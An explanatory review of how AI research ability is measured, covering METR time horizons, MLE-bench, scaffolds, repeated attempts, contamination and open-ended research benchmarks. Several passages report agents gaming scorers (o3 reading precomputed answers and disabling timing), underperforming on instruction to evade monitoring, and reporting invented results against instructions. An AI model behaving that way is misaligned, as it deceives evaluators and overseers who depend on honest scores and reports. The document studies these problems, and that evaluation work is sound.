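METR changed its set of tasks over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so the outcome was near the top of that range.

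By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Its estimate of the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimating that length requires tasks both shorter and longer than it, and Opus 4.6 passed most of METR's tasks. The few long tasks that remained also tended to be ones where the human completion time was a guess. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

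METR published a revised task suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review account, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work requiring judgement, on which models still trailed people.

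Growth continued on the longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that OpenAI's own data show a similar weakness on work that requires judgement. If GPT-6 Astra's curve had the slope of 0.6 used above, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to about eight hours at 80%.

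The change in pace makes a large difference over a year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year. With a doubling time of 196 days, the long-run figure METR calculated in January 2026, it grows 3.6-fold, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months it grows tenfold.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR draws its chart on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. The formula also treats every doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty for the AI system.

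Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They wrote METR's curve as log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t, which is the same formula with α = β log₂ h. Then they replaced log₂ t with a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others. All the AI systems share one spline, so its shape shows how difficulty generally rises with human time.

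The spline is close to a straight line for most of the range, as METR assumed, but it is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. So on METR's suite, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take a few minutes.

Suppose a model completes 50% of three-minute tasks and 45% of thirty-minute tasks, so its horizon is three minutes. A model that scores five percentage points higher on both has a horizon of thirty minutes, ten times as long. Outside the flat region, a tenfold increase requires a much larger improvement. Under METR's formula with a slope of 0.6, the new model would have to complete 88% of tasks at the length where the old model completed 50%.

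The spline might just be fitting noise. To check, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted their models on four of the groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They tried two versions of the spline model. The second also estimates the difficulty of each task using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that infers question difficulty and student ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Both versions predicted better than a straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. This evidence comes from pooling the AI systems, since the improvement was within the margin of error for most individual systems.

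This second version also deals with a problem in how METR's method treats repeated runs. If each run were an independent draw with the probability given by the straight-line curve, an agent's runs on one task would all agree about 60% of the time, but they all agree 83% of the time. A sixth run on the same task therefore adds little information, and more tasks would help most.

The criticism mainly concerns the systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which belong to the era of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of each system's general ability on the suite, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the units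 of human time are misleading.

The old suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty might turn flat or steep again beyond that length, and that a fitted straight line would not show it. A month later, METR's estimates had reached this range. If week-long tasks are little harder for AI systems than day-long ones, some of the recent growth in the estimates resembles the jump from 3 minutes to 30, but if they are much harder, the growth understates the progress. Finding out which is true requires results for individual tasks that take days.

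The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI systems in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian mention that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether AI systems succeeded. The relationship is strong on the software suite, which is the main reason to take these horizons seriously.

### How firm the numbers are

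METR has acknowledged several weaknesses in the curve. It has only two parameters, the horizon and the slope, so its estimates for easy and hard tasks cannot vary independently. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at tasks it rarely completes. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks, whether or not the model failed them.

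Choices in the analysis had little effect when models failed a good share of the long tasks, but they matter more now. In March, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of fitting the data, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR had also just corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

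The human times are uncertain too, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The confidence intervals around the horizons became only 14% wider. An error that shifted the human times for all the tasks in the same direction would be more serious. If it were as large as the typical difference between two people's times, it would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

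METR averages only the successful human attempts, which tend to come from people who were quick. Someone who gave up on a task after ten hours is evidence that a typical professional would need longer than the recorded time. When ErnestScribbler took these failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR describes a bias in the opposite direction, in which people who lack context take longer than an expert who already knows the work. Correcting the first bias gives the time for a typical outside professional, while correcting the second gives the time for an insider, so a single number of hours cannot be right for both.

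The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that halves every human time also halves every horizon, which leaves the number of months between doublings the same. A factor of 2.3 applied to a 40-hour horizon gives a range of 17 to 92 hours, or from two days of work to more than two weeks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the same factor shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

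An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler noted that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for an average professional, the horizons of recent models are too low, and the true growth is faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this, which is not public.

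Even a reliable estimate of past growth does not determine future growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the data from METR's suite of January 2026. The curves fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers a plain exponential because it fitted the models released between 2019 and early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. This is a good reason to rule out some curves, but it does not determine how fast the exponential will grow. Going from a horizon of one working week to one working month takes about two doublings, which would take a little over seven months at the pace of the November update and more than fourteen months at the pace METR first measured in 2025.

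## What changes a score besides research ability

Every score described so far comes from a model running in a particular scaffold, with a fixed budget and number of attempts. The same model can score very differently when any of these changes. *Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance through the scaffold, prompts, budget and repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a score too low, while other influences, such as solutions the model saw in training, make it too high.

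### The scaffold

The choice of scaffold changed GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench more than tenfold. Chan and colleagues found that the model won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. Agents in OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose scaffolds, often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although they were told to keep improving their work for 24 hours. AIDE keeps prompting the model until time runs out or it has written 500 candidate programs. MLAB's agents also opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

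The scaffold also affects the scores of newer models. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions. Several used Gemini 3.0 Pro with one graphics chip and 24 hours. Among these, the medal rate was 25.8% with the AIRA-dojo scaffold and 61.1% with FM-Agent 2.0.

The choice of scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 published papers with their code and data, and counted a run as a success if it beat the published result. With Modular, a standard scaffold adapted from METR's, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 24.5% of six-hour runs and GPT-5 in 9.4%. With ARG, the team's own scaffold, which explores a branching tree of solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 30.2% and GPT-5 reached 33.9%.

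An evaluator can't assume that the most sophisticated scaffold gets the most out of a model. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies on 18 research tasks, using the same model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. The simplest strategy, greedy search, keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, which is measured on data set aside for checking. Its average improvement was 0.192, where 1 would be the full range of a task's metric. The most complex strategy, a four-stage tree search, averaged 0.193, and another sophisticated tree search tied for last at 0.132. Greedy search did well on tasks where small changes often helped and stalled where they rarely did. The comparison removed each agent's own editor and some other parts, so the complex agents might do better in their original form.

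Even a good scaffold can be improved. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite a scaffold's code for eight days while the model inside it stayed the same. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites set a new best score on hidden data, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own scaffold, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, but the final version also matched or beat the company's scaffold on four benchmarks that weren't used to select it.

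A score usually understates a model's ability, because a better scaffold may exist. But a scaffold can also make the score overstate how well the model would do on other tasks. The AIDE scaffold, for example, includes its designers' knowledge of how to approach a Kaggle competition, and the model might not have that kind of help on a new kind of research problem.

### Repeated attempts

An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁸). Both figures are correct, but the 57% is relevant only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

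If the task is to make a program faster, the user can time eight attempts and keep the fastest, so the result of a single attempt understates what a company with plenty of chips could get from the model. In MLE-bench, the agent cannot see the test answers. An evaluator who picks the best of eight submissions by their medals uses information the agent did not have, so the result overstates what the agent could deliver. For Marin's question about why fine-tuning failed, eight agents might return eight explanations, and no program could pick the right one.

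Chan and colleagues measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts wins a medal, averaged over competitions. For a competition with *n* runs, of which *c* won medals:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no medal. One medal in 16 runs, for example, gives a pass@8 of 50%.

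The medal rate of o1-preview rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If every attempt at every competition had had the same independent 16.9% chance of a medal, eight attempts would have reached 77%. The actual gain was much smaller because some competitions were almost hopeless for the agent and others were fairly easy. Extra attempts were still enough to make up for the difference between two models, as GPT-4o with six attempts (17.0%) did as well as o1-preview with one.

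An agent that cannot see the test answers can legitimately choose between its attempts by validation score, but the winning score will tend to be too high. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the agent checks each on 1,000 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to be about 82.4% accurate. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines the gap between validation score and true performance for agents that also use each validation result to decide what to try next, a practice that could in principle make the gap large.

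Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. They attribute much of this gap to noisy evaluation. Agents that score their own work may split the data differently each time, and a bug can give a program a perfect score, so the agent keeps choosing it over later candidates. When the scaffold instead scored every candidate on the same hidden data, the medal rate after 24 hours rose from 46.5% to 57.8%. Poor evaluation had lowered the agent's score by causing it to discard its better solutions.

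### Time and computing power

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also varied the budget of their own agent, again with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 competitions:

| Graphics chips | Medal rate at 3 hours | At 24 hours | At 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 55.6% | 62.2% |
| 8 | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of about five points, so the results for four and eight chips are indistinguishable. A test with one chip and three hours would have greatly understated what the model could do. The extra chips helped because the agent could build on results from all of them. When results were not shared across the eight chips, the medal rate after 72 hours was 47.1%, no better than with one chip.

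An agent may also fail to use a larger budget. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second chip, its medal rate barely changed. The logs they read showed no attempt to use the chip, though an agent with a different scaffold might have used it. Raising the time limit from 24 to 100 hours did increase the medal rate, from 8.7% to 11.8%.

The way an evaluator divides a fixed time budget into runs can also change the score. Moukpe and colleagues ran GPT-5 in ARG for 24 hours per task, split into either four six-hour runs or two twelve-hour runs. The twelve-hour runs succeeded more often (49.0% against 33.9%), but the share of tasks with at least one success was lower (56.2% against 62.5%). Longer runs therefore look better if the evaluator reports the success rate per run, and shorter runs look better if the evaluator reports the share of tasks solved at least once.

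Differences in time and computing power can bias comparisons between agents and people in either direction. Kaggle entrants often had weeks or months, so a 24-hour limit puts agents at a disadvantage. But an agent with eight modern data-centre chips has far more computing power than a person using the single free chip Kaggle offers, although many entrants also used their own hardware.

### Contamination

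*Contamination* is a model's exposure in training to a task or its solution. It makes scores overstate ability, and Kaggle competitions are an obvious risk because winners often publish their methods. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset about the Titanic's passengers after seeing the first few.

The MLE-bench team tested for contamination in two ways. First, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition by averaging the probability it gave to each successive token of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. If memorised solutions were raising the scores, GPT-4o should have done better on the more familiar competitions, but the team found no correlation. Second, they rewrote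 all 75 descriptions to hide where the competitions came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The team also checked the medal-winning code for plagiarism against popular public solutions and found no copying.

These results are evidence against heavy reliance on memorised solutions, but the second test was not very sensitive. The difference between the two medal rates has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the test could have missed an effect of two points, or nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The rewriting also left the data unchanged, so a model might still recognise a competition from its data. Both tests covered only GPT-4o, and the results may not hold for the much stronger models that now win most of the medals. *AIDE* (2025), which describes the scaffold, found no significant link between an agent's results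 and how recent a competition was, but notes that only live competitions could fully exclude contamination.

Contamination makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones. If an agent fails a task whose solution may have been in its training data, the failure is, if anything, stronger evidence of low ability.

### Gaming the scorer

*Gaming the scorer* means raising the score without doing the intended work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, the larger task collection behind METR's time horizons. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which would be about 30% of runs, and o3 did it in every run of one RE-Bench task. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a graphics chip, but its submission looked up the answer that the scorer had already computed and disabled part of the timing.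 METR suggests that gaming may be more common on RE-Bench because agents there can read the whole scoring function, though the tasks are also harder and the scaffolds differ.

Telling o3 not to game the scorer hardly helped. METR tried several instructions on one task, with 20 runs each. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 gamed the scorer in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. The difference, 16 runs against 19, is too small to show that the instruction made things worse. METR knew of only one comparable case among its human experts, who had a financial incentive to score well.

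Undetected gaming makes a score too high. METR excludes the successful gaming it finds from its reported results, but acknowledges that it may miss some. Counting gamed runs as failures can make a score too low, because the agent might have been able to do the work without gaming. On DeltaML-Bench's news summarisation task, for example, the audit flagged every attempt by Claude Sonnet 4 in the six-hour Modular runs, and its success rate was zero. In ARG, the same model succeeded every time with no detected gaming.

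Across all 48 tasks, Moukpe and colleagues flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs in the Modular scaffold for gaming, and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. GPT-5's rates in Modular were about 10%, and neither model had any flagged runs in the ARG scaffold. The team built ARG and did not measure how often its audit misses gaming or flags honest work, so others need to confirm the zeros. The experiment by Srikanth and colleagues also suggests that the scaffold matters. The gaming rate on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32% as the scaffold improved, although nothing in the process selected for honesty.

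A model could also underperform deliberately, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. Moukpe and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Francis Rhys Ward and others in which agents, when told to, intentionally underperformed to evade monitoring. These experiments don't show that any model has done so unprompted in a capability test. If one did, its score would understate its ability. The usual remedies, such as allowing more attempts to offset bad luck, might not help because the model could deliberately fail every time.

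### Few tasks and few runs

Research tasks are expensive to build and run, so benchmarks often have few of them. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used five papers that had received special recognition at 2025 conferences. The agent got each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines (the earlier methods that the paper improved on), but not the paper's own method, and had to invent one that beat the baselines. To prevent copying, the researchers chose papers that had probably appeared after the models' training data ended, limited web searches to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 related web addresses.

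An agent using GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline. That run, on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, scored 0.589 on the main metric, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method. But on a second version of the metric, the agent's best result was below the baseline.

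One success in 15 runs is a rate of 6.7%, but even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.2% to 32%. An evaluator who had run each task only once would most likely have seen no successes and might have concluded that the agent could not do such work at all. Publishing only the successful run would have given the impression that it could.

Averages over runs can mislead too. In one task, which involved teaching a model new categories without it forgetting old ones, the baseline that came with the task already reached 99% of the published method's accuracy. The agent's best run reached 91%, which is close to the published method but worse than the baseline.

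Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried to find out why the agent failed. Resuming the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results. The agent still did not beat the baselines after being told the central idea of the missing method, which suggests that it had more trouble carrying out ideas than coming up with them. In another variant, agents could run several experiments in parallel. One agent cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty, and ended with a score of zero. A scaffold that reported the state of each job more clearly might have prevented this. More attempts would have added less variety than one might expect, since more than 20 runs on the task about learning new categories all used the same basic recipe. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so the low success rate is weak evidence about the best models of late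 2026.

A larger benchmark can still depend on a handful of tasks. In DeltaML-Bench, the five highest-scoring tasks supplied between 58% and 98% of the total improvement, depending on the model, scaffold and time limit. In FML-bench, the best tree search averaged 0.349 on one task, with a standard deviation of 0.339 over three runs. Noise of one standard deviation on that task would raise or lower the 18-task average by 0.019, many times the gap between the two leading strategies.

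### What to report with a low score

Chan and colleagues ask developers who use MLE-bench to report the model, scaffold, hardware and running time, whether the agent had internet access, and whether its prompt included any solutions. These details are enough to repeat a test, but an evaluator who claims that a model has low ability should also report results from several scaffolds, including at least one that works well on similar tasks, and how much effort went into adapting the scaffolds to the model. They should also give the number of attempts, the success rates for one attempt and for several, and the rule for choosing among attempts.

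Evaluations should report scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Results for each task, with confidence intervals, would show whether the average depends on a few tasks or lucky runs.

The evaluator also needs to read a sample of the failed runs and report how many ended in a crash, an invalid file, an early stop or gaming, and how many were serious attempts that did not work. They should also describe any checks for deliberate underperformance. If most failures are invalid files and early stops, as they might have been for GPT-4o in MLAB, the next step is to fix the scaffold and run the test again.

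## What a scored task supplies that a researcher must find

Good elicitation shows how well an agent can do the task it is given, but not how well it would have chosen a task, because the benchmark's makers made that choice.

Three more benchmarks help show how much a task can supply. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) adapts seven research competitions from machine-learning conferences, on problems such as merging language models or forecasting rain from satellite images. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) sets seven small training problems that each run on a single graphics chip. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has agents build six of the systems that companies use to develop AI agents. The table lists what these and two earlier benchmarks supply, along with the stage of research that would normally settle each item.

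| Supplied | Stage that would settle it | MLE-bench | AIRS-Bench | MLRC-Bench | 1GC-7RC | Singularity-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | High-level planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metric | Detailed planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some tests are secret |
| Data | Detailed planning | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some tasks lack training data | Yes | Mostly, with some choice of mixture |
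| Starting code | Prototype engineering | No | No | Working baseline | Working baseline | Minimal version |
| Time limit | High-level planning | 24 hours | 24 hours | 5 hours (10 for one task) | 40–120 minutes | 4–12 hours |
| Sign that a good solution exists | Analysing results | Human leaderboard | Published result | Winning human entry | Published results | Human-built system |

Researchers describe the openness of such tasks differently. Zhou and colleagues say MLE-bench and RE-Bench give agents substantial design freedom, while Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, class both as narrow tasks with a fixed metric. The two descriptions are compatible because the agent chooses how to reach the target but does not choose the target itself.

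### The decisions that disappear

Marin's research began with a decision that finding the cause of its fine-tuning problem was worth three long training runs. An agent given a question doesn't have to make that decision. It also learns that someone thought the question was important and could be answered with the available tools. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can improve a number by trial and error, but cannot use the same method to choose its hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle them.

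A supplied metric can also hide the phenomenon that a researcher needs to notice. Marin's three models differed in the size of their weights but hardly in their loss, so an agent told to minimise loss would have seen nothing to explain.

The data supplied with a scored task are often already set up for a fair comparison, whereas Marin's team had to arrange its own. In MLRC-Bench, for example, the agent develops its method on one part of the data, and the scorer tests it on another part that the agent cannot see.

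Starting code saves engineering time and makes failures easier to interpret. An MLRC-Bench agent can launch an experiment with a single command and may edit only the folder that contains its method. One of Owen's interviewees raised the problem of telling a bad idea from bad code. A working baseline with a known score helps with this, since a serious coding mistake will usually push the result below the baseline.

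With a fixed budget, the agent doesn't have to decide how much an answer is worth, but it still has to use the budget well. On 1GC-7RC, GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, used only about half of its time on average. Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 at four reduced effort settings on a 12-hour task. Its instructions were to use the full budget, but the runs stopped after 3.8 to 10.9 hours. The longer runs produced better systems.

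A scored task supplies the knowledge that a solution exists, which is easy to overlook because no file contains it. When an agent does badly in a Kaggle competition, it can assume that it has missed a pattern in the data, since human teams found one. After three disappointing trials of reformatted text, the Marin team had no leaderboard to show whether a fourth was worth running. A researcher learns something by showing that an approach doesn't work, but none of the five benchmarks gives credit for that.

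### Evidence that the missing parts are separate skills

These omissions would matter little if the ability to carry out experiments came with the ability to choose them, or if most AI research consisted of improving a fixed metric. Several experiments provide evidence about the first possibility.

MLRC-Bench gives the competition's baseline a score of 0 and the best human entry 100. The best agent, which used a Gemini model from December 2024, averaged 9.3, a result now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model rate each solution from 1 to 5 on innovativeness and four other qualities. The rank correlation between innovativeness and performance was −0.06, which means there was almost no relationship.

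So a high novelty rating from o1 did not indicate that an idea would work. It is less clear that inventing ideas and making them work are separate abilities, because most solutions scored close to the baseline, leaving little real difference in performance for any rating to predict, and o1 may have been a poor judge of novelty.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a GPT-4o agent ideas from the best human entries and from research papers. Across six of the seven tasks, these ideas raised its average score from −1.6 to 2.1. Its average across all seven fell from 5.4 to 3.5, but the drop comes entirely from the rainfall task, where GPT-4o scored 47.5 on its own, probably because similar solutions are easy to find online. The human ideas also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would make a meaningful improvement. The agent therefore lacked both good ideas and the skill to carry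 them out.

The 1GC-7RC experiment illustrates the difference between running many experiments and choosing useful ones. Kampa and colleagues gave seven agents five attempts at each of seven tasks, for a total of 245 runs. Qwen 3.6+ launched the most training scripts and had the lowest average score. In one attempt to predict which molecules inhibit HIV, it ran 36 scripts that all used the same basic type of network. Claude Opus 4.7 launched the fewest scripts, typically five to eight per task, and had the highest average score. It tried several designs and moved on when the gains shrank. Qwen may also be weaker in other ways, so the number of scripts may not explain the whole gap.

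On five of the seven tasks, Kampa and colleagues attribute the best result to one unusual trick that no other agent found. Four agents found the five tricks between them:

| Task | Agent | What it did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel of an image | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Made the model average its predictions over the image and two flipped copies |
| Classifying molecules | Claude Opus 4.6 | Combined three known improvements to a standard network |
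| Predicting forest type from a table | GPT-5.5 | Blended a neural network with two older methods |
| Forecasting electrical transformer temperatures | Kimi K2.6 | Trained a simple model on absolute errors, although the scorer used squared errors |
| Classifying news articles | GPT-5.5 | Blended a neural network with a classifier based on word counts |

All of these use known techniques, most of which the agents probably knew, but only the winners thought to use them. Kampa and colleagues conclude that agents find it harder to think of an unconventional approach than to carry out a sensible plan. The evidence is suggestive, but they looked for explanations after they knew which runs had won, and one can usually find something that only the winner of a contest did.

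TastyBench is a more direct test of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are promising. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. The papers are about training language models by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and were chosen because they proposed new algorithms for reasoning, mathematics or coding. A language model reads short descriptions of the ideas, without the results, and repeatedly chooses the more promising of two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and several weaker models were all about equally bad at reproducing the citation ranking. Longer descriptions of the methods helped little.

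TastyBench describes citation speed as a flawed measure of a paper's value and does not conclude that the models had worse taste than people. Citations also depend on who wrote a paper and how widely they publicised it, which a description of the idea does not reveal, so even an excellent researcher might do poorly on this test. The brief descriptions may also have left out the technical details that made some ideas work.

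*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 real decisions from biology laboratories instead of citations. The agent receives the records that existed when the laboratory chose its next experiment, and makes its own choice. This choice is then compared with the laboratory's decision using a checklist of 20 to 22 criteria. The best agents, based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

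The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. This is fairly good evidence that even recent models can understand results well but still choose the next step poorly. However, the evidence comes from biology and from a startup that works on this problem, and the laboratory's own choice of next experiment may not always have been the best one.

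### MLR-Bench: a free choice of project

A benchmark that supplies less leaves more of these decisions to the agent. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 201 topics from machine-learning workshops, such as how to build trust in language models. The agent must come up with an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and write a paper. It chooses its own question, method and metric.

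With that freedom, every paper may measure something different, so one numerical scorer can't grade them all. Instead, two language models grade the work from 1 to 10 on qualities such as novelty and soundness. To check the grades, Chen and colleagues recruited ten experienced conference reviewers and assigned two to each paper. The models' scores differed from a reviewer's by about as much as two reviewers' scores differed from each other.

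Matching the level of agreement between human reviewers is a low standard, because they often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading conference reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A model judge can meet this standard and still be unreliable about any particular paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that the automated reviewer it tested cannot be trusted on its own.

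The grades for ideas also differed little between strong and weak models. Ministral-8B, a small model, averaged 7.68 overall, while the best models averaged 8.11. Either the small model's ideas were nearly as good as those of much larger models, or the judges gave high marks to anything coherent.

The judges were more useful when they could inspect the experiments. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, run experiments for ten projects, it reported results from invented or placeholder data in eight of them. It often did this after the code had failed to run, and it continued even when the instructions forbade it. The judges, who could read the code and logs, caught more of these cases than the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers.

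Invented results remain common with newer agents. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. A grader who reads only the paper may therefore reward good writing about experiments that never took place.

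### FrontierML: a hidden final test

FrontierML scores an agent's final model or method with a numerical test that the agent can't see. The startup Synthetic Sciences released the benchmark in November 2026 with 25 open problems, including how to pre-train a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, agents have 12 hours, powerful graphics chips, and access to collections of papers and datasets. They must design their own experiments, devise measures of progress, and decide how far to trust those measures.

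This requires the agent to choose what to measure, a decision that most scored tasks remove. An agent that chooses a misleading measure may spend 12 hours improving the wrong thing, as a researcher can. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average normalised score, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models tested reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem.

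A low score on FrontierML is harder to interpret than a low score on RE-Bench, where the agent can see what it has to improve. The agent may have had a poor method, or a good method and a poor way of measuring it. It may also have interpreted an open problem reasonably but differently from the people who wrote the hidden test. Synthetic Sciences has published 15 of the problems with full records of what the agents did, so other researchers can check which of these happened.

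### Singularity-Bench: a free choice of design

In Singularity-Bench, the goal is fixed but the agent designs almost everything else. In one task, it has 12 hours and four chips to train a language model from scratch, and it chooses the size, architecture and training method. In others, it builds a program that serves a large model to many users, or a scaffold for coding agents. The scorer compares each result with that of an established human-built system on the same hardware. The overall index is the agent's result divided by the human system's (or the reverse, where lower is better), averaged over the six tasks, so the human systems score 1.

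Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. It beat the human system on five of the six tasks and scored 0.533 against the human system's 0.539 on the sixth. These results are strong evidence that the best agents can make many connected design decisions without a detailed plan.

The largest win came in the mid-training task, which shows the type of judgement the benchmark tests. The agent gives a small language model extra training before a fixed round of reinforcement learning. It doesn't know which tests will measure the result, so it must choose the data through its own experiments. Opus 5.5 noticed that its model was answering coding problems in the wrong format and added suitable examples. The final model averaged 31.9% on the hidden tests, compared with 17.5% for the human recipe. But much of the gain came from preparing the model for the answer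 format, and the human recipe was a published, general-purpose mixture. Without this task, the index would fall from 1.25 to 1.14.

Freedom of design also makes it harder to trust the score, because the scorer has to run software that the agent wrote. Zhou and colleagues had models try to cheat. In a widely used testing framework, cheating succeeded on all six tasks, and some methods still worked after the team added a language model to audit the runs. The team then built stronger safeguards, which stopped every attack the team tried. A future agent might find an attack that the team did not try, and the risk grows as the agent controls more of the system.

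### Whether engineering scores predict judgement anyway

Even if judgement is a separate skill, a defender of scored tasks can argue that the scores predict it. Abilities often rise together, so the models that are best at engineering may also be best at choosing experiments. An evaluator could then use an inexpensive engineering score to estimate judgement.

The rankings give this argument some support, because the same few models do well on tests that require quite different decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Singularity-Bench, comes second on FrontierML and shares first place on LabBench. GPT-6 Astra is also near the top of FrontierML and LabBench.

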